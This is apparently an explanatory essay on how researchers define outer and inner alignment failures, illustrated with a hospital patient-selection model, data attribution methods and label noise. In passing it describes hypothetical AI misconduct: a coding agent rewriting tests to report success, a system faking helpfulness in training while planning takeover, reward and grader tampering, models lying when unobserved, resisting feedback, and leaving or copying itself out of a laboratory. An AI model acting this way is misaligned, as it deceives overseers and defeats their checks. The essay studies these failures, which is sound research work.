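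Wentworth replied to the point about common usage that he was not arguing about definitions. He said he had drawn out a consequence of Hubinger's definition of outer alignment that Hubinger seemed to have missed, and that replacing "inner alignment" with "silly beans" would not affect the argument. Hubinger answered that he had meant the expected reward to range over all data, not just the training data. Ngo and Hubinger were therefore right that Wentworth's conclusion does not follow from the definition Hubinger intended, although it does follow from the formula with E_train.

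### The restated claim

After this exchange, Wentworth added an update to his post. He accepted that the others' definitions divide the problem in a reasonable way, though he found the names misleading, and he restated his claim in their terms:

outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation → alignment

"Outer alignment" now concerns only the objective, and a separate term covers the differences between training and use. Wentworth concluded that bad objectives and generalisation errors need attention whether or not mesa-optimisers exist, and that mesa-optimisers add a separate problem only where they exploit flaws in the search. Hubinger agreed that generalisation errors can occur without a mesa-optimiser.

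The implication holds almost by construction. If the objective favours good behaviour in use, good performance in training carries over to use, and training finds the best-performing policy, then no source of failure is left. The conclusion about mesa-optimisers is more open to dispute. When several policies tie for the best training score, full optimisation doesn't determine which one the learner picks. If learners tend to pick mesa-optimisers, and these generalise worse or cause more harm when they generalise badly, then mesa-optimisation matters even under full optimisation. Wentworth's formula would count the harm as generalisation error, but someone trying to prevent it would still want to know about the mesa-optimiser.

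Which failures count as outer is then a matter of definition, and the same dispute has come up again since. *A misalignment taxonomy*, a later post that lists kinds of inner and outer misalignment, classifies it as inner misalignment when a biased training signal steers a model away from its objective. A commenter called this case outer, without disputing what happens in training. Someone replied that by this reasoning any failure to generalise could be described as a failure to specify the right training regimen, and preferred to ask whether the objective departs from the intention or the AI system departs from the objective.

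### Changing the data but not the loss

Wentworth's original definition suits an engineer who can't change the loss function. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, took a similar view in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* (2022), which frames outer alignment as a problem of data quality. For reinforcement learning, he considers outer alignment solved if some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy does. Errors in the data that reverse this order are outer alignment failures. He warned that these errors could be mundane, since even a perfect method of supervision could end in catastrophe if the people carrying it out made mistakes.

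One commenter objected that outer alignment is no more a data problem than a cosmic-ray problem, since the right cosmic rays striking a processor would also produce an aligned model. Perfect data might be enough in theory, but real solutions have to work with data that people can obtain, which means choosing the data and the architecture together. Hilton replied that several serious proposals, including debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge), use generic objectives such as reinforcement learning and would all fail without good enough data. He also agreed that good data does not guarantee robustness, which he treats as a separate problem.

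At the hospital, the engineer could add 20 patients who have the scanner mark but are not in high need. Selecting by the mark would then produce 20 mismatches in 1,020 records, an average loss of about 0.02, while selecting by need would still have a loss of 0. The mark rule would no longer be optimal, although the loss function would be unchanged. Under Wentworth's definition, the engineer should look for rules that, like the mark rule before the addition, fit every record but would select the wrong patients. Ngo's complaint that nearly every failure counts as outer matters less here, because the engineer can change only the data. It matters more to a team deciding whether to rewrite the loss, collect more records or use a different kind of model.

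The engineer can't choose a fix from the label "outer" alone. The spending labels need replacing, the scanner data need patients who break the pattern, and the children's hospital needs records of children. If the model is flexible enough, adding data can never fully solve the problem. A model that memorised all 1,020 records and rejected every new patient would also have a loss of zero. The engineer has to rely on the learner's inductive bias to avoid such a model, however many records the hospital collects.

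## Classifying by faulty feedback or by the change that would have prevented the failure

Engineers who need to know what to repair can start with the feedback their model received, since they can inspect it. In 2023, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described a rule that classifies a failure as outer if the feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model still generalised badly. Richard Ngo had proposed another test in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), which was to identify the main cause of the misbehaviour by considering how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent it.

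### Inspecting the feedback

An investigator can apply the feedback rule in four steps:

1. State the intended target and decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Compare the feedback that the training examples received with the target.
3. If it rewarded bad behaviour or penalised good behaviour, call the failure outer.
4. If the feedback was good and the model behaves badly on new cases, call the failure inner.

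The hospital's doctors could re-examine the 1,000 past patients and compare their judgements of need with the labels. Suppose the labels record past spending, and the doctors find 80 patients in high need whose label is 0 because the hospital spent little on them. Training penalised the model for selecting these patients, so the failure is outer. In the scanner and children's-hospital cases, the doctors find no wrong labels, so both failures are inner.

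Hubinger's broad sense of inner alignment gives the same three answers, but only if the billing office's labelling counts as part of the objective. The feedback rule doesn't depend on this, because it compares the labels directly with what the staff wanted.

The two approaches classify faults differently when training never exposed them. A reward of +100 for stepping on lava fails Hubinger's test even if the training environment has no lava. The feedback rule counts only rewards that an agent received, so if the agent later walks into lava, the failure is inner. Under the same rule, the failures of Shimi's two maze designers are both inner, because both designers gave good feedback by rewarding their agents for reaching the exit in every training maze.

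A designer planning a repair can reasonably ignore such faults, because correcting the lava reward and training again without lava would produce the same agent. Under the feedback rule, "outer" means the designer should improve the feedback, and "inner" means they should widen the range of training cases or change how the model generalises.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defends a version of this rule for agents that learn from rewards. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls misalignment outer when the reward function rewards behaviour directly contrary to what the programmer wanted, or penalises behaviour the programmer wanted. One of his examples is a coding agent that earns points for passing tests and can replace the tests with code that always reports success.

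Byrnes's account of inner misalignment assumes a particular design. The programmers write a reward function, which scores what has happened, and the agent learns a value function, which estimates beforehand how good a plan would be. Training brings the value function closer to the reward function, but the two can still differ on unfamiliar plans, and the agent chooses plans by the value function. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but they reject it because of their learned values. In an AI system, the reward function can correct a bad plan only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself out of the laboratory.

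In *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes also describes a case where his definition gives an unwelcome result. If inner alignment means that the value function predicts rewards accurately, then an agent becomes more inner aligned when it learns to value hacking its reward signal, since hacking would produce reward. Byrnes still considers this a bad change and recommends setting the outer–inner distinction aside in this case. Ngo puts reward tampering in a third category, whereas Hubinger counts it as an outer alignment problem.

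### Right outputs or right reasons

"Good feedback" can mean feedback that rewards right outputs, or feedback that rewards them only when the model produced them for the right reasons. Shah pointed out that the choice of definition can change how a failure is classified. Suppose a coding model writes useful code only to win its overseers' trust. Under the first definition, the overseers gave good feedback, so the failure is inner. Under the second, they rewarded a bad motive, so the failure is outer.

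The scanner failure also switches between inner and outer. All the labels are right, but training gave the highest score to a model that selected patients for a bad reason, their scanner mark. The spending labels are bad feedback in both senses, so that failure stays outer. The children's hospital failure probably stays inner in both, because a model can judge adults for sound reasons, such as a fast resting pulse, that no longer hold for children.

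Labels alone can't reward a model for using the right reasons, since they only show which output was correct. The staff would also have to do something like erase the mark from a scan and penalise the model if its prediction changed. Byrnes avoids this difficulty by assuming what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. Almost all rewards in the research literature are behaviourist. If the reward also depended on what the system was thinking, he says, it would sometimes be impossible to sort failures cleanly into outer and inner. Yet he advises against the kind of training that his definition suits best, because he believes behaviourist rewards would always produce badly misaligned "brain-like AGI", his term for future systems that learn by methods similar to the brain's.

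Even when only outputs matter, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the feedback was good. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. A model might lie whenever nobody can check. The failure is outer if some of its lies got past the raters during training and earned rewards, and inner if the raters caught every lie and the model still learned only to avoid detection. To decide, the investigator has to find out whether the raters missed any lies.

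### Looking for the main cause

Ngo began with a test close to Hubinger's. If a policy behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment, the failure is outer when the original reward function would score that behaviour highly, and inner when it would score it low. He thought the test became unclear when the new environment differs greatly from training, because people could reasonably extend the reward function in several ways.

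His refinement starts from the fact that no training takes place in the new environment. The misbehaviour must therefore come from the rewards given in training and from how the policy generalises, which depends on its inductive biases. Ngo calls a failure outer if incorrect rewards were the primary cause and inner if inductive biases were. He considered this a rough classification, since both affect everything a policy does, and suggested making it more precise by measuring how much the rewards would have had to change. As a procedure:

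1. Describe the misbehaviour precisely enough to test for it.
2. Look for the smallest change to the training rewards that would have prevented it, with the same learner.
3. If a small and easy correction would have been enough, call the failure outer.
4. If it would have taken very large changes, or if no change would have worked, call the failure inner.

In the spending-label example, the staff correct the 80 wrong labels and retrain the model. If it now selects high-need patients regardless of cost, the original problem was an outer alignment failure.

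In the scanner case, no change to the labels can help. The mark and high need coincide in all 1,000 records, so a label that disagrees with one also disagrees with the other. If the staff changed 30 labels, selecting by the mark and selecting by need would each produce 30 mismatches. Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, so the failure is inner. The failure at the children's hospital is inner too, because relabelling adults would not teach the model about children. This fits Ngo's expectation that failures far from the training conditions will more often be inner.

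The two procedures give different answers when the data contain an error that had little to do with the failure. Suppose the scanner records also include 10 labels that a clerk copied wrongly. The feedback rule, read literally, classifies the failure as outer because some of the feedback was wrong. But if the staff correct the 10 labels and the retrained model still selects by the mark, Ngo's test classifies the failure as inner. His test is better here because it doesn't base the classification on an error that made no difference.

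Ngo also applied the test to goals, which he defined as features represented inside a network that correlate strongly with its estimates of how good different outcomes are. A misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. This version probably excludes the hospital's classifier, because it treats a policy without goals as neither aligned nor misaligned. His main-cause test for behaviour also applies to policies without goals.

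### Tracing a failure to single examples

Ngo suggested that researchers might measure causes with techniques that trace an output to particular training examples, a field known as training-data attribution. If a few easily corrected examples had a large effect on the misbehaviour, he would call it a clear outer failure. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the field's basic question as a counterfactual about how the model's prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example.

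The direct way to answer is to remove the example, train again and compare the two models. The hospital could do this 1,000 times with a small model, but nobody can retrain a large language model once for every training document. Influence functions estimate the result from the model that already exists:

influence of z on z′ = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation. The gradient g(z) describes how the loss on z changes with small changes in each parameter. The Hessian H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H estimates, up to a scaling factor, how the trained parameters would shift if z had counted for less in training. Multiplying the result by g(z′) estimates how this shift would change the loss on z′. A high positive value means that the output would have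 been less likely without z.

To investigate the spending labels, the staff could take a high-need patient whom the model passed over and use the model's wrong answer, 0, as z′. They could then check whether the most influential examples are among the 80 with wrong labels. They would have to check the labels because a high influence score alone doesn't show that the feedback was bad. In the scanner case, the records that did most to teach the model to use the mark could all be correct.

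### How reliable the estimates are

The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. For large models, researchers also have to approximate H. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on GPT-2-type language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both halves of a fact, and trained a second model on the remaining text. For outputs that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

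On average they did, but the results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right property. For agreement between a noun and a reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent in the largest model, although a simple keyword search scored 100 per cent. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent with one collection of texts and 26 per cent with Wikipedia.

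Some of the other sentences may also have influenced the model. With one of the approximations, 66 per cent of the top sentences for facts from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. Such sentences can teach a model which answers are common, but they would mislead an investigator looking for the examples that taught a particular fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame". They also cite earlier work on much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

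Other methods follow the training run step by step instead of looking only at the finished model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their estimates of an example's influence with the measured effect of leaving it out of one training step. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the examples in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Their improved method reached 0.73 to 0.84 on GPT-2 but only 0.28 to 0.67 on the larger Llama 3.2-1B, depending on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). In tests on small image classifiers, the error was larger when more training followed the step, which suggests that the influence of examples seen early in a long run is especially hard to estimate.

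Repetition also makes it harder to trace what a model learned to particular documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that the attribution method TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share that another method, EK-FAC, found fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

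Yu and colleagues say these methods fail partly because they average over all the words in a document, although only a few words state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only a hundredth of its size under the alternative loss they recommend. Using that loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of the right documents that the methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

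They also tested the new loss on an existing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With the new loss alone, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. For EK-FAC, it grew from 30 to 46 per cent when they also counted only the highest-scoring words. Tests like this come closest to what Ngo's rule requires, because they show what happens without the suspected examples. For now, attribution is more useful for choosing which examples to suspect than for deciding whether they caused a failure. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

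### How many bad labels, and which change

Nobody has said how many bad labels make a failure outer. A strict version of the feedback rule would call a failure outer if even one label in 1,000 were wrong, which would make nearly every real failure outer. Ngo's test avoids this problem but needs its own threshold, because it has to separate small changes from large ones.

The size of a change also depends on what is counted. Correcting the spending labels may require doctors to review all 1,000 records, or possibly millions at a national hospital chain. That is a large change if we count labels, which would favor classifying the failure as an inner alignment problem. But it is also one simple change, because doctors replace the billing office as the source of the labels. Counting sources makes more sense for biased labels because the errors have a common origin.

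Counting single labels also goes wrong when there are more wrong labels than the failure required. Suppose that any 50 of the 80 wrong labels, but no fewer, are enough to teach the model to pass over patients on whom the hospital spends little. Correcting 30 or fewer would not prevent the failure, so each label appears harmless when tested alone, although together they caused it. The smallest change that would prevent the failure is to correct 31 labels, and any 31 would do. An investigator therefore has to test groups of labels, and has no reason to blame one group of 31 rather than another.

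Different kinds of change may also each be enough to prevent a failure. The staff could have prevented the scanner failure by cropping the mark out of the images, by adding 20 patients who have the mark but are not in high need, or by using a learner that doesn't favour such marks. Ngo's test covers only changes to the rewards, which is why the failure was classified as inner. If adding patients also counted, the failure would be outer, because 20 more records would have prevented it. The test gives a definite answer only after someone has decided which changes to consider, and a hospital that can easily collect records may decide differently from one that can't.

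### Verdicts that move as feedback improves

Ngo accepted that his classification would shift over time. When he wrote, rewards depended only on a policy's behaviour, but speculative proposals would also base them on a network's internal activity. If these worked, developers could penalise bad reasoning directly, and more failures would count as outer because better feedback could have prevented them. The scanner failure might be inner for a hospital that can only check outputs, but outer for one that can detect and penalise reliance on the mark.

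He considered this "a feature of my definition, not a bug". On his account, an outer failure is one that people know how to prevent through feedback, so turning an inner failure into an outer one is a step towards fixing it. This is a good reason to use the definition if the aim is to guide research. The definition is less helpful for keeping records of incidents, since the share of outer failures could rise just because the tools for giving feedback had improved. Anyone comparing failures from different years would need to know what feedback was possible in each year.

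The main-cause test also has to change for systems that keep learning while people use them. Ngo proposed asking how quickly new feedback could change such a system's goals. He calls misbehaviour an online outer failure if developers could have trained it away in time, because their choice of rewards during use was then mainly responsible. He didn't specify whether this could take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates, and preferred to treat it as a matter of degree. The acceptable number depends partly on the danger, because even very good feedback comes too late if a system can cause a catastrophe in a few steps.

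If new feedback could not have changed the goals in time, the investigator has to ask whether better rewards earlier in training would have worked. One commenter doubted that feedback would matter once a system was capable enough to resist it, since the system could secretly alter its own training to cancel the updates.

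## The case against sorting failures into outer and inner

To apply any of the rules so far, someone must first settle another question, such as what counts as good feedback or which changes to consider. Rohin Shah, who described the feedback rule, concluded in 2023 that researchers should stop sorting failures into outer and inner. Other critics object to the picture of training behind the two terms.

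### A quiz for alignment researchers

A few months before publishing his criticism, Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two scenarios and asked them to classify each as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous.

Both scenarios involve an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers describe what they want and merge the resulting pull request if they judge it useful, which earns the system a reward. During training they never misjudge a pull request. Once in use, the system builds farms where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The longer scenario adds that the system noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while planning to take over the world and build the farms.

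Most people called the shorter scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the longer one inner. Shah argued that this can't be right, because the longer scenario is the shorter one with more information. If the trick makes the failure clearly inner, someone who doesn't know whether there was a trick should answer "inner" or "ambiguous".

Shah suspected that people were responding to what each description emphasised. The shorter one covers only the training process, which suggests "outer", while the longer one covers the model's reasoning, which suggests "inner". This explains the answers but gives no way to sort failures, since most involve both a training process that produced a bad model and reasoning by that model that led to harm. He also considered that people might reserve "inner" for deliberate deception, but thought this fitted less well because the shorter description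 would then be ambiguous.

Two other explanations would make the answers consistent. The researchers may have assumed that Shah had told them everything relevant, and so concluded that there was no trick because he hadn't mentioned one. Or they may have thought a trick so unlikely that they were perhaps 99 per cent sure the shorter scenario was an outer failure. Shah doubted both explanations. People often describe what an AI system does without describing its reasoning, which nobody understands well, and he expected most of the researchers to find a trick reasonably likely. One commenter replied that they had reasoned roughly in the second way, though with less than 99 per cent confidence. Another noted that the longer scenario never mentions pull requests after the takeover, so the system may seem to have abandoned its original objective.

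The quiz is weak evidence of lasting confusion, because the group was small and Shah reported that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the scenarios. But careful readers also disagreed in the comments on his post, and their answers were each consistent but incompatible with the others. Steven Byrnes called both scenarios inner, because the programmers never rewarded behaviour they didn't want. Another reader thought both were closer to outer, because the programmers' decisions to merge never properly defined what the system should be scored on. A third called both scenarios failures of outer and inner alignment at once.

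### Parts of a plan

Shah traced the disagreement to what the reward would have been in cases where nobody gave one. The farms are an inner failure if the objective was "how well the pull request implements the feature, as judged by a programmer", but an outer failure if it was "the probability that a programmer would merge it". The two objectives agree throughout training, so nobody could tell which one the developers used, even from a complete record of what happened. Shah saw advantages in the feedback rule and in the main-cause rule from *Outer vs inner misalignment*, but objected that the feedback rule depends on a definition of good feedback and the main-cause rule on a single root cause, which often doesn't exist.

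He proposed using the two ideas to structure a plan for building an aligned system:

1. Decide what "good" feedback means.
2. Create a process that gives good feedback on any situation and action.
3. Find new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the problem by adding them to training or changing the system's architecture.

Step 2 roughly corresponds to outer alignment and step 3 to inner alignment, but the boundary depends on step 1. If good feedback must reward right actions only when the system chose them for the right reasons, then checking for deception belongs to step 2, although researchers traditionally treat deception as an inner alignment problem. Shah would therefore avoid both terms even in a plan. He prefers to discuss feedback quality, the data distribution, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

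In these plainer terms, the hospital's labels record spending, its records contain no low-need patient with the scanner mark, and its records contain no children. Hubinger and Wentworth could accept all three descriptions while disagreeing about which failures are outer.

Paul Christiano made a similar point in an interview on the AXRP podcast. He doesn't think one can generally look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step strategy of developing an objective that captures what humans want and then building a system that has internalised that objective and optimises for nothing else. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, quotes the interview at length and objects to the strategy itself.

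### Reward as a tool for shaping

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that developers don't need an objective that represents what they want. A loss or reward function changes a network's parameters step by step. Turner compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

He illustrates this with an agent that learns to play Pac-Man. The agent gets negative rewards for running into ghosts and positive rewards for eating dots. Each reward slightly changes its predictions of how well different actions will turn out, and it comes to prefer actions that keep it alive and eating. The agent's network never receives the reward function itself. If someone overwrote that function's code after one update and restored it before the next, the trained agent would be the same.

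If reward works in this way, a useful reward doesn't have to describe the intended behaviour. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifting the paws isn't the final goal, but rewarding it makes standing easier to teach. The hospital's staff could first train their model to predict diagnoses, hoping that it would learn signs of illness before they trained it on need. Predicting diagnoses is the wrong objective for selecting patients, but training on it first might improve the final model.

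A reasonable-looking penalty can also do damage. Turner imagines an AI system that already cares about people. Its trainers test it by making it believe that someone outside the laboratory is dying, and it leaves without permission in order to help. They penalise it for leaving, which may make it less inclined to help people in danger.

Turner also doubts that developers should want the second step of the strategy to succeed. Suppose a grading procedure estimates how many diamonds each of a system's plans would produce, and the system adopts high grades as its goal. The system then has a reason to look for plans whose output the grader overestimates. Turner is 95 per cent confident that such graders will have inputs that earn high scores for reasons unrelated to the task. He adds that a physical device must calculate the score, so a capable system could raise it by altering the device. A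 penalty for tampering would not prevent this if the system aims for a high long-run score, because the penalty would last only a few steps and the inflated scores would continue.

Turner also objects to Hubinger's appeal to infinite data because, in reinforcement learning, an agent's choices affect what data it receives. For example, someone who likes sweets and refuses to see a dentist will never learn what rewards a visit would bring. "All the data" might mean that the agent tries every possible action in every situation, but Turner doesn't know what that would mean in the real world.

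Turner's evidence from people is more speculative. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising the output of his brain's reward system. Turner infers that human values are inner alignment failures relative to that system, and that aiming for perfect inner alignment therefore rules out the only known way such values have formed. He estimates this evidence at about one bit, which roughly halves the odds that inner alignment is the right approach. Someone who began at 50 per cent would move to about 33 per cent.

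Turner allows some exceptions, such as chess, where the whole board is visible and the rules define a win exactly. There, he is happy to reward winning and let training do the rest. Hubinger has also conceded part of the argument. Turner quotes him as saying that "our biggest mistake" in formulating the terms was to presume that an aligned model must come from finding an aligned loss function and then a model that optimises for it. Hubinger later gave Turner a looser definition, in which developers write the reward with a goal in mind and want the model to learn that goal, even if a clever system could fool the reward function. Turner disagreed less with this version.

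A reader who reviewed the essay accepted that loss functions shape networks without directly determining their goals, but thought this made alignment harder because developers have less control over the result. The criticism is fair. Turner gives good reasons why a reward need not specify the goal, but he doesn't show how to predict which goal a series of rewards will produce, and he calls that the central unsolved problem.

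### Training that acts on a model's thoughts

Byrnes defends the outer–inner distinction, but not for feedback that depends on a system's thoughts, which is the kind he recommends. He suggests that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might link the designers' intentions directly to the system's goals. Such a solution would not fall under either outer or inner alignment.

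Suppose the hospital's engineers build a detector that reads the network's internal activity and adds a penalty whenever the network uses the scanner mark. As training continues, the network comes to represent the mark differently, the detector misses it, and the penalty stops. The failure is outer because the training signal no longer penalises reliance on the mark, but it is also inner because the network changed internally in a way that escaped the penalty. Nobody can judge the quality of this feedback without examining what the network has learned.

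Shah replied to Byrnes that the terms can still have meaning here if "good feedback" means feedback that encourages the right action for the right reasons. Under that definition, the failed detector would be an outer problem. Shah's own objection was that most failures are a complicated mix, whatever definition people choose.

### Deciding responsibilities in advance

Chris Leong, in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, attributes much of the difficulty to applying the terms "outer" and "inner" to narrow systems. He says researchers first used them for AGI, where the reward was supposed to cover all human values. A system that only answers questions seems to need only a reward for correct answers. If it kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions, one could call the failure outer, because the reward should have penalised kidnapping, or inner, because the reward was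 right for its domain and the system generalised badly. Leong proposes defining which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the training process.

The hospital's staff could agree before training that the labels must reflect need for every patient in the records, and that the training process must produce a model that ignores irrelevant marks and works for children. Whoever supplied the labels would then be responsible for the spending failure, and whoever ran the training would be responsible for the other two. This would settle who has to fix what, but another hospital could divide the work differently and classify the same failures differently. The agreement also wouldn't cover failures that nobody had anticipated.

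A commenter proposed separating two uses of the terms, and Leong agreed that this was probably clearer. As threats, outer misalignment means catastrophe caused by problematic rewards, and inner misalignment means catastrophe caused by a system that pursues undesirable objectives, whether or not the rewards were problematic. As parts of a safety proposal, outer alignment means providing rewards that a particular system could maximise with good results, and inner alignment means making sure the system tries to maximise them. Developers can address a threat without solving the matching part of the proposal. For example, AI control researchers aim to limit the harm from inner misaligned systems without first making them inner aligned.

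### Sorting by stage instead

Research on fairness in machine learning offers a different classification. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, argue that the phrase "data is biased" hides the process that produced the data. They describe a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. A colleague's model, which predicts job applicants' suitability from human ratings, rarely recommends women. He also adds more records of women, but the model does not improve because the new ratings carry the same prejudice.

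Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm:

- historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model
- representation bias: the sample contains too few cases of some kind
- measurement bias: a recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for what people care about
- aggregation bias: one model serves groups for which the same feature means different things
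- learning bias: modelling choices make performance gaps between groups worse
- evaluation bias: the test data don't represent the people on whom the model will be used
- deployment bias: people use the model for something other than its intended purpose

Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a series of functions. A function s selects the sample, r turns the features people care about into recorded features, and t does the same for labels. Training then produces the model f. They use this notation to show which fixes can work. Changing s adds cases, but those cases still pass through r and t, so collecting more records is unlikely to fix measurement bias.

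The spending labels are a case of measurement bias, because t has turned need into spending. The hospital should therefore change how it obtains labels. The children's hospital is a case of representation bias, because the sample doesn't match the people on whom the model will be used. If the designers had intended the model only for adults, using it there would also be deployment bias. Adding children's records would help, but aggregation bias could remain if those records left out age, because the same resting pulse means different things in babies and adults.

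The scanner mark is harder to classify. It could be representation bias, because the sample lacks low-need patients with the mark, or measurement bias, because the scanner added something irrelevant to the recorded features. It might also be learning bias if the choice of model made reliance on the mark more likely. Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap, but this causes less trouble than the overlap between outer and inner, because each category suggests something the engineers could try: new patients, cleaner scans or a different learner.

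The scheme also covers harms that the outer–inner distinction leaves out. If the hospital tests its model on other patients from the same scanner, the mark will still predict need and the test will miss the failure, an example of evaluation bias. A good model could also do harm because doctors trust its predictions too much, which Suresh and Guttag class as deployment bias. But the scheme barely covers capable agents that pursue the wrong goal, the danger that Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" to describe.

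### The reply from defenders

Even Shah accepts that some failures are easy to classify. The boat in CoastRunners is a clear case of specification gaming, and the CoinRun agent that went to the coin's usual place is a clear one of goal misgeneralisation. In such games a program calculates the reward, so people largely agree on what it would have been in situations that did not occur in training. It is less certain how a person would have judged a pull request that was not in the training data.

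BlueDot acknowledges several criticisms of the distinction but still teaches it in its course, partly because the terms are so widely used. One of its own examples could be classified either way. A company wants an AI system to raise its share price, and in training the system is rewarded when positive news articles about the price appear. Once deployed, the system hires journalists to write such articles even though the price hasn't risen. BlueDot calls this inner misalignment because the system pursues articles instead of a higher price. But the training reward was also for articles, so the failure could also be called outer misalignment.

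The better defence is that the terms "outer" and "inner" suggest different repairs, which Shah counted as a main benefit of the feedback rule. Suresh and Guttag describe a heart-attack model whose data had correct labels but too few women, an inner failure under that rule, and collecting more records helped. More records didn't help their hiring model, which had learned from bad ratings, an outer failure. The colleague could have avoided collecting more ratings by checking the existing ones first.

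## Whether biased labels are a wrong target or poor evidence of the right one

Researchers usually call a failure outer when it comes from wrong labels, and most of the rules classify the failure from the hospital's spending labels that way. But wrong labels do not always make a wrong target. If doctors judge need correctly and a clerk then mistypes one label in ten, the labels are still evidence of need, though weaker evidence. The pattern of the errors matters more than their number, because a model can learn an error as a general rule only if the error correlates with something in the patients' records.

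### A hundred wrong labels of two kinds

Suppose 250 of the hospital's 500 high-need patients live in a district where appointments are hard to get. The hospital spent little on 100 of these 250 patients, so their label is 0. Every other label is right. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly has a loss of zero but misses all 100, or 40 per cent of the district's high-need patients. A model that selects exactly the high-need patients disagrees with 100 of the 1,000 labels and has a loss of 0.1, so training favours the worse model.

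Now suppose that doctors label all 1,000 patients by need, and a software fault flips 10 per cent of the labels at random. Again about 100 labels are wrong, but they fall evenly across all kinds of patients. Let p be the share of patients with a given record who are in high need, and q the share who have the label 1:

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Whenever p is above or below one half, q is on the same side. With enough data, a model that gives each kind of record its more common label therefore makes the same selections as it would with clean labels, so the most accurate rule is unchanged.

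The same reasoning works for two labels at any error rate below 50 per cent. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) extends it to more labels. With ten, the rate can approach 90 per cent, provided the errors fall evenly on the other nine. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, with infinite data and a symmetric loss, the best classifier for evenly corrupted labels is also the best for clean ones. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for all possible labels add up to the same total whatever the model predicts. Counting mismatches meets this condition because a yes-or-no prediction always matches one label and misses the other.

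With only a thousand records, however, a flexible model can fit the 100 flipped labels one by one and repeat the errors for new patients who closely resemble the mislabelled ones. More records from the same source would correct this, because right labels would outnumber wrong ones for every kind of patient. Adding spending labels, by contrast, would only provide more evidence that the hospital spends little on the district.

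### When errors change the best rule

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, offer a way to find out which patients the errors affect. They compare how clearly the noisy labels and the true ones favour an answer, and call the ratio relative signal strength. For two labels it is

(q − ½) / (p − ½)

or zero if the ratio is negative. A positive value means that the best rule for the noisy labels agrees with the best rule for the true ones. For the random flips the value is 0.8 for every kind of patient.

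For the spending labels, the signal depends on what the records contain. If they list past appointments, a model can recognise the 100 patients on whom the hospital spent little. All 100 are in high need but none has the label 1, so the signal is zero and the best rule for the labels does not select them. In this case, the biased labels change the target. But if nothing in the records separates the 100 from the other 150, then 60 per cent of patients with such records have the label 1. The signal is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the most accurate rule selects all 250, so the bias only weakens the evidence.

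Wrong labels more easily change the decision about borderline patients. Suppose 70 per cent of the district's patients with a certain record are in high need, and 40 per cent of those high-need patients have the wrong label. Then only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of the patients with that record have the label 1, so the best rule changes from selecting them to passing them over.

Zhu and colleagues prove that where the two best rules disagree, no learner trained only on noisy labels can be sure of avoiding the error, however many labels it has. In the worst case, even a learner that knew which patients' labels to doubt could do no better than guess. Where the rules agree, training as though the labels were clean is nearly the best possible method.

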